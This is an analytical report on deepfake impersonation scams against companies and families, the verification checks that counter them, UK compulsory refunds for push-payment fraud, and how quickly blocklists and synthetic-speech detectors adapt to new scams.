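*Deepfake videos looked so real*, from Biometric Update, recounts how an Arup employee in Hong Kong suspected phishing in early 2024 because a message mentioned "secret transactions". A fake video call reassured him, and he made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. He checked with head office only afterward, and the check immediately exposed the fraud. Checking before the first transfer would have prevented the loss. Arup had recovered none of the money by early 2025, according to *Arup Deepfake*, an account by the security company PurpleSec.

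In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and told him to expect a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer. In the call that followed, the caller spoke with Vigna's southern Italian accent and said he was using a different phone because the deal was confidential. The executive grew suspicious and then began to hear something slightly mechanical in the voice. He asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

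The finance director of a multinational company in Singapore was less fortunate in March 2025, although his company got its money back. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives the dates:

- 24 March: someone posing as the chief financial officer contacts him on WhatsApp about a restructuring, and a supposed lawyer has him sign a non-disclosure agreement.
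- 25 March: he joins a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive.
- 26 March: he transfers more than $499,000.
- 27 March: the scammers ask for another $1.4 million. He realizes what has happened and alerts the bank, which tells the police.
- 28 March: police in Hong Kong freeze the $494,000 that has reached accounts there, while police in Singapore seize the rest.

The police account mentions no attempt to check with the real executives before the payment. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), issued on 12 March, had already described almost exactly this scam, including the WhatsApp message, the faked executives on Zoom and the lawyer with the non-disclosure agreement.

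By May 2026, scammers in Singapore were using the same method to impersonate more important people. One victim received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet, then joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, according to The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reports that the scammers wanted funding related to the Strait of Hormuz crisis and that a fake lawyer followed up. The victim sent at least S$4.9 million.

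In the largest case, US prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. None has stood trial on these charges, and lawyers for one of the men deny them. According to the indictment, an employee would get an email and then a call from a fake chief executive about a confidential deal, and would then be referred to someone impersonating a lawyer, who would say where to send the money. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (Katersky, 2026) lists losses for six of the victims, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a UK financial technology company.

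At least one attempt failed in October 2024, when the back office of a New York investment bank stopped a transfer that an employee had authorized. Brinsa reports in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the group was after about $2.85 million, and notes that the indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in.

In the four cases from 2019 to 2025 where reports explain what first made the employee suspicious, it was the request or the circumstances. The warning signs included a missing reimbursement, talk of secret transactions, an odd phone number and a second demand for money. Only the Ferrari executive noticed a flaw in the fake, and by Lepido's account he was already suspicious. In two of the four cases, the criminals raised suspicion by asking for more, so employees might have taken longer to notice a scammer who asked for only one payment.

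The cases also show that scammers can keep using one script for nearly two years, so a company that learned to recognize it in 2024 could still have benefited in 2026. The messages to Ferrari in July 2024 included a confidential deal, a non-disclosure agreement and a helpful lawyer. In Singapore 22 months later, a fake lawyer was still following up on faked calls.

### Attempts that never become public

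These cases are a biased sample. Ferrari declined to comment on the attempt, and Lepido's account relies on unnamed people who knew about it. The insurer never named the energy firm, and Arup's name took months to come out. An employee who calls the real boss, learns that there is no secret deal and deletes the message is unlikely to appear in a newspaper. The public record therefore probably makes clever questions look more important than they are, and routine call-backs look less important than they are.

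The US indictment gives a rough idea of how many attempts fail. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The six losses the article lists total $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. If the other victims lost as much on average, there were about 24 victims in all, or at most about 1% of the targets if "thousands" means at least 2,000. If the other victims lost only $1 million each, there were about 100 victims, or at most about 5%. Many of the remaining targets may simply have ignored an email, so this doesn't show that identity checks saved them.

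Successful scams also go uncounted. The alleged takings average about $77 million a year, more than twice the losses the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025, although some victims were outside the United States.

The UK figures have a similar gap. The financial technology company's $11.6 million is roughly £9 million, but UK Finance recorded only £5.6 million in losses to scammers impersonating chief executives in all of 2025. Unless the company paid in 2024, when the total was £11.9 million, UK Finance didn't count its loss in that category. The company may have paid from an account abroad, or its bank may have classified the fraud differently.

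A few large cases can also create the appearance of a trend where there is none. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, reports that UK Finance recorded losses of £3.3 million in the first half of 2026, more than double those of a year earlier. But if losses in the first half of 2025 were below £1.65 million, those in the second half must have been about £4 million, so losses fell in the most recent six months.

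### Checks that don't depend on spotting the fake

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, explains that an attacker then has to control two channels at once. This check remains useful longer than listening for a mechanical tone, which gets harder to hear as voice cloning improves. A call to the number in the company's records reaches the real boss however good the clone was.

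A company can also require the check for every large payment to a new account. This protects employees who suspect nothing, like the finance director in Singapore, who was apparently quite convinced until the second demand. Checking a genuine request takes only a few minutes of the boss's time, which matters because almost all unusual requests from the boss are genuine.

Calling back works only if the number comes from somewhere the criminals don't control. In the US case, they generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee's search for the name would have seemed to confirm the story. Ringing the lawyer's firm through its switchboard and asking for that lawyer would have been a much better test. A call-back can still fail if criminals have taken over the real person's phone number, or if an employee is too intimidated to ring the chief executive.

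Two-person approval depends on the second person judging the request independently. Suppose a scammer's story would convince each of two approvers 30% of the time. The scammer would get both approvals 9% of the time if they judged the story independently, but 30% of the time if the second signed whatever the first had approved.

Scammers can also try to keep the second person from hearing about the payment. Brinsa quotes a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", that one of the accused kept. If an employee asked whether any colleague had also signed the non-disclosure agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected this question and that the answer was "not yet". After that, asking a colleague would feel like disobeying the boss. Heaton recommends a written rule that no deal is too confidential for the normal approval, since a genuine director can always tell the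 second approver about it.

A company can delay the first payment to a new account, without waiting for its bank to do so, to give the employee time to have doubts. The chief executive of the energy firm became suspicious on the day he paid, and the finance director in Singapore the day after, so a two-day hold would have lasted until both were suspicious. However, a demand for more money alerted the finance director, and criminals who knew about the hold could wait for the first payment to clear before asking again. Time alone is also not enough, since the finance director had already been in contact with the scammers for two days before he paid.

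A question that only the real person can answer needs no preparation, which is probably why it worked at Ferrari. The executive thought on the spot to ask which book his boss had recently recommended, and the answer was private. A question about the boss's home town would be much weaker, because anyone can look that up. Criminals who have read the boss's messages may know even recent details, though, and the real boss may forget the answer.

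A family can agree on a code word in advance and ask a caller for it. The word has to be secret, and relatives have to remember it when they are frightened. They also have to let the caller say it first, because a caller who hears the word can repeat it.

A kidnapping scam in California in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to use a code word. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes how a man played a mother a few seconds of what sounded like her daughter crying, then cut it off before she could ask her daughter anything. The mother could have told the man to get the code word from her daughter, but he was shouting at her not to speak and asking whether anyone was with her. She wired $5,400 to Mexico over five hours and doesn't expect to get it back. The scam ended when she called her daughter, who had been at work all day.

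Calling the relative directly is probably the better first check for families too, with the code word as a backup if the relative doesn't answer. The order not to speak and the fake lawyer's demand for confidentiality both served to stop the victim from checking with someone else. Better fakes do little to weaken these checks, but scammers can still get better at talking people out of using them.

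### From the first case to common practice

The FTC warned families four years after the first known case, and Singapore businesses waited six years for a joint advisory telling them to "establish protocols" for verifying video calls from executives. That advisory also referred readers to one from 2024 on the signs of a deepfake. Authorities elsewhere may have advised companies sooner, and companies that already required call-backs or two approvals for other reasons didn't need to wait for advice about deepfakes.

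Officials still teach people to look for flaws in fakes. The March 2025 advisory told employees to examine the sound and picture of a video call. A month later, the police left this out of the shorter list of advice they published with the finance director's case. But in May 2026 they released footage of the fake call with the prime minister and explained how they had found signs of fakery in it. Such footage shows people how the scam works, though the next fake may not have the same visible flaws.

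These cases give only indirect evidence of how many companies now use such checks. According to *Boards aren't ready for the AI age*, a March 2026 commentary in Fortune, companies had no established protocol for a faked chief executive who authorizes a fraudulent acquisition. The alleged victims in the US case include a bank, a mutual fund company and a financial technology company, all of which one would expect to have strict payment rules. Either their rules didn't cover these payments, or someone talked the employees out of following them. The New York bank did have a control that worked, but these cases don't show whether such companies are common.

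The evidence about households is even weaker. In October 2026, Arshad's article still recommended that families set up a code word, and the University of Central Florida gives similar advice. This suggests many families don't have one, but doesn't show how many.

If most companies would still pay a new account on an executive's word without checking, the lag between the first known case and common practice is already more than seven and a half years. The lag would be shorter if many companies have adopted call-backs, which may have gone unnoticed because successful checks get little publicity.

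A survey of company policies could overstate how often employees verify requests, because employees may not follow the rules under pressure. If 60% of companies require a call-back and their employees make it in 70% of the cases where they should, only 42% of fake requests would get a call-back. Companies could measure how often employees call back by running exercises like those they use for phishing. A cloned voice would ask for an urgent, confidential payment, and the company would count how many employees call the real executive before approving it.

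## How long do banks take to adapt to new payment fraud?

When a scammer uses a cloned voice or faked video call to trick a customer into sending money, the bank sees only a payment from someone who has logged in correctly and wants to make it. Its controls can therefore work as well against a perfect fake as against a clumsy one, provided something about the payment itself looks suspicious.

The United Kingdom has unusually good records of how banks adapted to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. These records don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

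### Eight years from complaint to compulsory refunds

The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about transfer scams in 2016. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), gives the dates of the main steps that followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Which? makes its complaint |
| May 2019 | A voluntary code on refunds begins |
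| 2019–2020 | The largest banks start checking the payee's name before a transfer |
| October 2023 | The PSR first publishes each large bank's record on scams and refunds |
| December 2023 | The PSR settles the final rules for compulsory refunds |
| 7 October 2024 | Refunds become compulsory |
| 30 October 2024 | A new law lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer |

Banks that signed the voluntary code promised to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant transactions, but a victim's chance of a refund still depended on the bank. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. Among the signatories, Nationwide refunded 85% of losses from scams before the compulsory rule and the Lloyds group refunded 49%, according to the PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026).

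The name check, which helps mainly against criminals who redirect a payment, spread more quickly. The largest banks' checks covered about 90% of transactions before the PSR extended the checks to smaller firms in 2023 and 2024. Name checks now cover about 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the system that moves money between British accounts almost instantly.

Under the compulsory rule, a victim reports the scam to her bank, which has two hours to tell the bank that held the scammer's account. Her bank normally has to refund her within five working days, although it can pause that deadline while it investigates, until the 35th working day at the latest. It then collects half of the refund from the scammer's bank.

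The bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund and doesn't have to pay more than £85,000. It can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. Customers have to claim within 13 months of the last payment. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

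Making the receiving bank pay half of the victim's refund was the biggest change. Before October 2024 it generally paid nothing, although every scam of this kind needs an account to receive the money. Criminals often use "mules", people who let them use their accounts, sometimes unwittingly, and can choose whichever bank checks least. According to the PSR, customers of the payment firm Prepay Technologies received £3,132 from scams for every £1 million paid to them in 2024 before the rule began, compared with £67 at the NatWest group.

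### What a bank can see when the customer wants to pay

The sending bank knows how much its customer usually pays and to whom, and it may also have software that analyses how she handles her phone. If a criminal uses her stolen password to make a payment, something will probably look odd, but everything may look normal if he has persuaded her to pay him herself. A fraud technology company told Frontier Economics that sometimes "your customer doesn't appear to be a victim of fraud".

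Long scams can make a large payment look ordinary, because the customer may have already paid the same account several times. Victims of romance scams make nearly ten payments on average, according to UK Finance, and scammers usually ask for small amounts first. A single small purchase is also hard to catch, and one payment firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent".

Scams are also so rare that even accurate software can stop many more genuine payments than scams. In the first year of compulsory refunds, about 90 of every million Faster Payments were part of a scam that someone reported within three months. Suppose a bank's software could stop half of those and only one genuine payment in 1,000. Out of a million payments, it would stop 45 scam payments and about 1,000 genuine ones, or about 22 genuine payments for every scam payment. Banks therefore have good reason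 to save their strongest measures for large or unusual payments.

The receiving bank has different evidence, because it can see a recently opened account taking money from strangers and passing it on within minutes. It can freeze the money or refuse to open the account in the first place. But neither bank sees the whole chain, and banks still share little information in real time. One small firm told Frontier Economics that the fraudsters it blocks open accounts elsewhere.

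Speed matters because stolen money is hard to get back. In the first year of the rule, sending banks recovered 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund. Delaying a payment gives staff time to talk to the customer, but the scammer may have already told the customer to expect the call and what to say. Bank staff call convincing a customer that they are being scammed "breaking the spell", and it can take several calls, some lasting hours.

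A bank can also use its app to expose impostors. In 2024, one large bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone with the customer, which works even if the caller sounds exactly like an employee the customer knows. It also introduced rules to detect this scam. The bank says these changes helped cut reports of criminals impersonating it by more than 70%. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since UK cases of police and bank impersonation fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025.

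### What banks changed, and how quickly

Frontier Economics asked 23 banks and other payment firms what they had done since April 2023. Twenty had improved their monitoring of outgoing payments, about 15 had changed their warnings, and about 12 were contacting customers more. Only eight had introduced holds on risky outgoing payments. Most had also improved their monitoring of incoming payments.

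Firms that had never signed the voluntary code often had more catching up to do. One expected compulsory refunds to raise its losses to £15–20 million a year, so its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls. The firm built new detection models and a system for holding payments until staff had checked them. Its losses were about half the forecast, although it was handling many more payments. The forecast may have been too pessimistic, but the firm made these changes by the time the rule took effect or soon after.

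Another firm that had not signed increased its weekly fraud alerts by 207% during 2025, and the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%, so it prevented nearly as much fraud per alert as before. If a bank only lowers its threshold for suspicion, each extra alert would normally prevent less fraud, because the bank has already flagged the most suspicious payments. So this firm probably also got better at telling scams from genuine payments, unless there was more fraud to find.

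A third bank supplied figures that come close to showing the success rate of scams. In 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted APP scams before the payment went through, and it says this share had risen by 43% since 2021. If that is a relative increase, the bank detected about 37% in 2021, and the share it missed fell by a quarter, from 63% to 47%. The true success rate may have fallen by less, because customers can insist on paying after a warning, and the bank can't count attempts that neither it nor the customer noticed.

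Individual improvements can be much faster. After one bank upgraded an outside company's scoring model in October 2025, it detected 55% more fraud by value than in the previous month. A single month's figures could reflect a surge in fraud, but they show that a bank doesn't need years to start using a better detector. Criminals adapt even faster, and one firm said that when a bank changes its system, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days".

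### Losses in the first year of compulsory refunds

To find out whether scams had become less costly, Frontier Economics collected monthly data from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so that recent scams would be comparable with older ones. It then fitted this equation:

monthly losses = a + b₁ × transition + b₂ × after + summer adjustments + error

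"Transition" is 1 from January to September 2024, when firms knew the final rules and were preparing for them. "After" is 1 from October 2024 to September 2025. Both are 0 in other months. The constant a is the normal level of losses between April and December 2023, and b₂ is the change from that level once refunds were compulsory. The summer adjustments allow for higher losses from June to September.

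Losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month (b₂), which is 21%, or £73 million a year. The estimate is £7.0 million a month if the transition starts three months earlier, and £5.5 million if it starts three months later. Losses fell by more relative to the money people sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. At an average of 1.7 payments per scam, that is nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. But the number of payments had risen to 44,600 by June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Some firms said criminals had begun asking for several small payments to avoid setting off alarms, so part of the increase may come from more payments per scam.

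Firms supplied their data between December 2025 and February 2026, less than six months after the latest scams in the data. Some late reports may therefore be missing, which would make the fall look slightly larger than it was.

A more serious problem is that the rule applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. The 21% figure compares actual losses with what they would have been if nothing had changed since 2023. Frontier Economics considers this cautious, because more online payments and better AI tools would probably have pushed losses up. But losses had been falling before the rule. UK Finance puts Faster Payments losses at £504.5 million in 2021 and £380.2 million in 2023, a drop of 25%. If they had kept falling at that pace, they would have been about 20% lower by the rule's first year. That trend depends on the starting year, though, since 2021 was a peak during the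 pandemic and losses in 2023 were 9% higher than in 2020.

The timing also doesn't show whether the refund rules reduced losses. The PSR found that losses at the 14 largest banking groups were already 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Refunds weren't yet compulsory, but the PSR had already settled the rules, so banks may have been preparing for them, or an earlier decline may have continued.

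Differences between firms are better evidence that the rule helped, because the firms with the most to lose from compulsory refunds tended to improve the most. The five firms whose customers had received the most scam money, as a share of all the money they received, cut that share by 52–94%. Among the five with the lowest shares, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. For money sent to scammers, the five firms with the highest rates cut them by 43–88%, while changes at the five with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

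Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The worst firms started with 25 to 40 times as much incoming scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. Weak firms may also have had the easiest improvements to make, or faced other pressure from regulators. At Guavapay, one of these firms, nearly 11% of incoming payments came from scams, and the Financial Conduct Authority barred it from taking on new customers.

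In its July 2026 statement, the PSR attributes the whole £73 million fall to its policy. Frontier Economics calls the refund rule a key driver but says it can't measure how much of the fall the rule caused.

### Why UK Finance reports a rise

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two results seem to conflict but measure different things.

| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
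|---|---|---|
| Change in losses | 21% fall | 19% rise |
| Periods compared | October 2024–September 2025 with April–December 2023 | 2025 with 2024 |
| Date of each scam | When the victim paid | When the bank closed the case |
| Payments covered | Faster Payments within the UK by consumers, very small businesses and small charities | All bank transfers, including those abroad and by larger businesses |
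| Scams reported late | Left out after six months | Included |

The wider range of payments explains little of the difference. UK Finance's closest equivalent to Frontier Economics' measure, Faster Payments alone, rose by 20%.

Delays in discovering fraud affect how losses are counted. If someone paid into a fake investment in June 2023 and discovered the fraud in January 2025, UK Finance would normally include the loss in its 2025 total. Frontier Economics would leave it out because the victim took more than six months to report it. Data from Refundee, a company that helps victims claim refunds, suggest that investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light.

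But late reports of investment scams can't explain the whole rise. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figures for Faster Payments were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Losses to purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025, and a buyer usually notices within weeks that the goods haven't arrived. UK Finance also says delayed discovery alone doesn't account for the increase.

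Losses may have fallen around the time the rule took effect, then started to rise again during 2025. The increase in scam payments that spring and summer is consistent with this pattern, which a 12-month average would hide. If this is what happened, both reports are accurate for the periods they cover, and criminals had partly adapted to the new controls within a year.

One year of data shows very little about investment scams, which matter most here because they cause the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Frontier Economics estimates that the total fall would be £91 million a year if scams reported late had declined as much as the others. It considers this plausible because these scams tend to be large, which gives banks a strong reason to stop them. But that reason is weaker when victims claim after the 13-month limit or pay a cryptocurrency exchange, since the rule doesn't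 cover payments to exchanges. If Refundee's cases are typical, many victims of investment scams will miss the limit.

### Fraud through other payment routes

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses from scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. That £39 million increase is more than half the size of the £73 million fall in Faster Payments losses. A scammer who can't keep a British account open has a reason to ask for a foreign transfer. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from criminals avoiding the rule.

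Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they were already rising before the PSR settled the rules, and they fell slightly after refunds became compulsory. Most firms included these payments in the data behind the 21% estimate, so the estimate already reflects much of the increase.

The rule also excludes transfers between two accounts at the same bank. Scam payments of this kind rose from 1,646 in 2023 to 17,959 in 2025, but the sums were small, so losses reached only £9.2 million.

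Displacement affects whether the policy was worth its cost. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in losses. Adding the possible £18 million from scams reported late to that fall and subtracting the entire £39 million increase in foreign payments gives a result, after firms' extra spending, between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was probably worthwhile, because it expects fraud would otherwise have grown.

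### Does liability set the pace?

In Britain, compulsory refunds influenced banks more than publishing their performance did, though the comparison is rough. The PSR began publishing each large bank's record in October 2023, hoping that embarrassment and lost customers would push the worst ones to improve. Firms told Frontier Economics that they used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and customers didn't leave the poor performers in noticeably greater numbers. The firm whose chief executive led the review said that reducing its exposure to compulsory refunds was "the main driver behind the investment".

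Banks that already refunded most victims described a smaller effect. One said it would have done its work on outgoing payments anyway, but that having to pay half of each refund when its own customers received the money made it easier to justify spending on mule detection. This is what we would expect if liability matters, because the bank's liability had risen for incoming payments but fallen for outgoing ones, where the receiving bank now paid half.

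Banks also act for reasons other than liability. Those that signed the voluntary code generally had less scam money coming into their accounts than other firms, even though the code didn't make them pay for it. Some firms that hadn't signed did just as well. Many said they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust.

Liability for fraud losses does not guarantee fast progress either. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, yet UK Finance's figures imply that criminals got 39% of what they tried to take through card fraud in 2016 and 31% in 2025, a drop of only a fifth in nine years.

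Fraud with stolen card details shows why progress can be slow. Banks made it harder by sending customers one-time codes to confirm purchases, and the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132 over those nine years. But criminals learned to talk people into revealing the codes, and the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses hardly changed.

Liability seems to do more than published rankings to make banks act, but that doesn't show liability matters more than public awareness of scams. UK impersonation losses had already fallen substantially before refunds became compulsory, and warnings and name checks probably helped. Nobody has compared similar banks that differed only in how much they had to refund or how well they warned their customers.

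### Careless customers and delayed payments

Some banks argue that compulsory refunds encourage carelessness, a problem economists call moral hazard. One firm said a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook no longer has a reason to check the seller, because the bank will cover the loss.

There is little sign of widespread carelessness so far. In a PSR survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest are unlikely to take more risks because of it. Only about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the increase began before the policy and didn't speed up afterward.

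Refunds may still have made buyers less careful with small purchases. Scam payments for goods rose by more than 10% after the rule began, which could mean that buyers took less care or that criminals made more attempts. Banks also find the negligence test hard to apply, so they may refund careless customers without recording them as careless. Awareness of refunds could also grow. Among people who had been refunded before, 53% were confident that they would get their money back if they were scammed again, compared with 25% of those who had never been scammed.

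False claims are another risk. A group of 18 firms suspected the claimant of fraud in about 2,600 cases a quarter after the rule began, up from 1,500. All the increase came from the larger firms outside the voluntary code. Banks confirmed such fraud in only 0.5% of claims by value, but they have little time to investigate.

Holding or questioning payments can also inconvenience honest customers. The PSR had expected this to cost consumers £6–25 million a year. Frontier Economics found some added inconvenience, mostly for people making risky kinds of payment, and no sign that people were using Faster Payments less. But it didn't estimate the cost or report how many genuine payments banks stopped. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from banks being more suspicious of payments in general.

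### Who else should pay

Banks say that they are paying for other companies' failures. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text, yet banks are the only sector that has to refund victims. The imbalance is smaller by value, since cases that begin online account for 32% of losses. The banks' complaint is still reasonable, because a bank usually can't act until the victim is ready to pay, whereas a social network can remove the advertisement that started the scam.

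Banks can see the payment and the account that receives it, which a social network can't, so the banks' argument doesn't mean they should pay less. If platforms had to share the cost, banks and platforms would both have a reason to use the information they have.

Singapore divides responsibility differently. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes a bank or phone company pay if it failed to perform specific duties, such as sending alerts about transactions or blocking suspicious texts. But the framework covers only phishing that leads to payments the customer didn't authorise, so it wouldn't have helped the Singapore finance director who made a transfer after a deepfake video call.

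Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers more kinds of business than the British rule does. It provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, with large fines for failure. Victims can seek compensation from a business that broke its obligations, but they have no automatic right to a refund and may have to show which company failed.

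In the United States, federal law protects customers when someone else makes an electronic payment from their account, but generally not when a scammer persuades them to make it themselves. Banks in the euro area have had to offer name checks since October 2025, about five years after the largest British banks had to. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Platforms that had been told about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the banks.

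## How quickly do platforms, phone networks and automated detectors catch up?

A bank can usually stop a scam only when the victim is about to pay. Browsers, social networks and phone companies can act earlier, when the victim opens a fake website or answers a call. How quickly they catch a scam depends on how familiar it is. Security companies have dealt with fake login pages for decades, and most of these pages disappear within days of someone reporting them. Detectors may miss speech from a new voice generator for months, until developers collect examples of it and retrain the detectors.

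### How long phishing pages last

Many phishing emails link to a fake login page. Browsers check the address against a blocklist of known malicious sites and show a warning if they find it there. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how many people reach these pages before the warnings begin. For a year from October 2018, they tracked visits to pages impersonating one large financial company. Many of these pages loaded logos or other files from the company's website, so the company could see 4.8 million victims arrive.

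The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Security organizations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full strength, by which time the attack was three-quarters over. About 62% of visits came before detection. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims, and some pages stayed online for up to nine months.

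*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes after they appeared in a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Half the pages were offline within 5.5 hours, although the average was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, picked up only 18% of the addresses and took 4.5 days on average. By then, 84% of the phishing sites were gone. Most disappeared because their web address stopped working, which could mean that someone shut it down or the criminals had finished with it.

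These figures don't show that blocklists have become slower since 2019. Oest and colleagues studied impersonators of a single company and counted detection by any security organization. Lee and colleagues compared addresses with a downloaded copy of Google's list, but Chrome can also check suspicious pages as they load.

Lee and colleagues also found that pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with about two hours for pages that hardly changed. They conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it survive. But because they visited each page every 30 minutes, they could record 100 changes only on a page that had already lasted two days, so the comparison is very weak evidence for their conclusion.

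Blocklists are also slow to add domains that other lists already include. According to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), two public lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, typically added a phishing domain about four days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group had listed it. A third list typically took two and a half years.

Software can save time by looking for whole phishing campaigns instead of single pages. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find others from the same criminals. The system flagged addresses a median of eight days before experts at Japan's computer emergency centre verified them. It raised no false alarms in tests on top-ranking websites, but those are probably the easiest genuine sites to recognize.

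### Scams that don't ask for a password

Blocklists are much worse at catching scam sites that don't try to steal login details. In October 2026, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (*ReDence*, 2026) examined about 550,000 websites with new security certificates and confirmed that 4,042 were scams. Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen and two popular browser extensions together blocked 27.5% of them at first. They caught 61% of the sites that tried to steal login details but only 17% of the rest.

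The table shows Google's results for some of the 17 types of scam. The last column covers only sites that Google began blocking during the following week.

| Type of scam site | Blocked at first | Blocked within seven days | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 44% | 70% | 30 hours |
| Tech support | 34% | 58% | 43 hours |
| Investment | 13% | 29% | 78 hours |
| Online purchase | 13% | 27% | 96 hours |
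| Employment | 11% | 25% | 83 hours |
| Rental | 5% | 22% | 128 hours |

The researchers reported every site to all four services immediately, which probably improved the seven-day figures. Google still let people open 71% of the investment sites after a week. Investment fraud causes most of the AI-related losses that the FBI records.

A fake bank page is probably easier to catch than a fake investment site because software can compare it with the real bank's page. The investment site may not copy anyone, and a real one would also ask for money, so someone has to look around the site and check its claims to recognize that it's fake.

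Kaur and colleagues built a program, based on two small language models, that investigates a website in about 44 seconds. It clicks through the site, fills in forms with invented details and searches the web for the supposed owner. On one site offering a free backpack, it found that the reaction buttons under the "winners'" comments did nothing, that the countdown restarted at zero, and that claiming the prize required a credit card.

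After training on seven types of scam, the program caught 98% of sites from five other types. An older detector with a fixed list of features caught 82% of online purchase scams but only 18% of prize scams. Checking what a site does seems to work much better on new scams than checking for known features, just as focusing on what a caller asks for seems to help people recognize new scams. Trained analysts given two minutes per site correctly identified 37 of 60 scams.

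The program's results on live websites look almost too good. In the earlier test, it wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 genuine sites, or about 3%. At that rate, it would have flagged roughly 17,000 genuine sites in October, but it flagged only 12. Some of the difference, though perhaps not all, is because the test used genuine shops, lenders and similar businesses, which are easier to mistake for scams than most websites.

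### Why detectors miss new voices

A synthetic-speech detector is a neural network that turns a recording into a score. Developers give it thousands of recordings labelled "real" or "fake" and adjust it in small steps until the fakes score higher than the real ones. They then choose a threshold above which the detector reports a fake.

The network learns whatever separates the fake recordings in its training data from the real ones, not what makes a voice human. Sun and colleagues describe "fingerprints" left by the part of a generator that produces the final sound. Compression or background noise can hide them. If a new generator leaves a different fingerprint, the detector may score its speech as real.

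Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate. This is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. A detector that guessed at random would score 50%.

Detectors' results depend heavily on the test. In a recent research competition, ASVspoof 5, detectors were tested on 16 kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The best entry among those allowed to use extra training material had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 29% for a standard older design, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes detectors.

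Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems, without retraining them. The best had an error rate of 29%, and four had error rates of 47% or more. Under the usual assumptions, 29% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, which is between those of the players in the 2021 and 2026 listening games, although the clips were different. Three detectors did worse than guessing, perhaps because a feature typical of fakes in their training data was more common in this test's genuine clips than in its fakes.

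This test may be misleading about background noise. When Sharma and Wang added hiss to only the fakes, the best detector's error rate fell from 27% to 17%, even though noise should make detection harder. The detector could have been telling noisy clips from clean ones, whereas on a real phone line genuine voices are noisy too.

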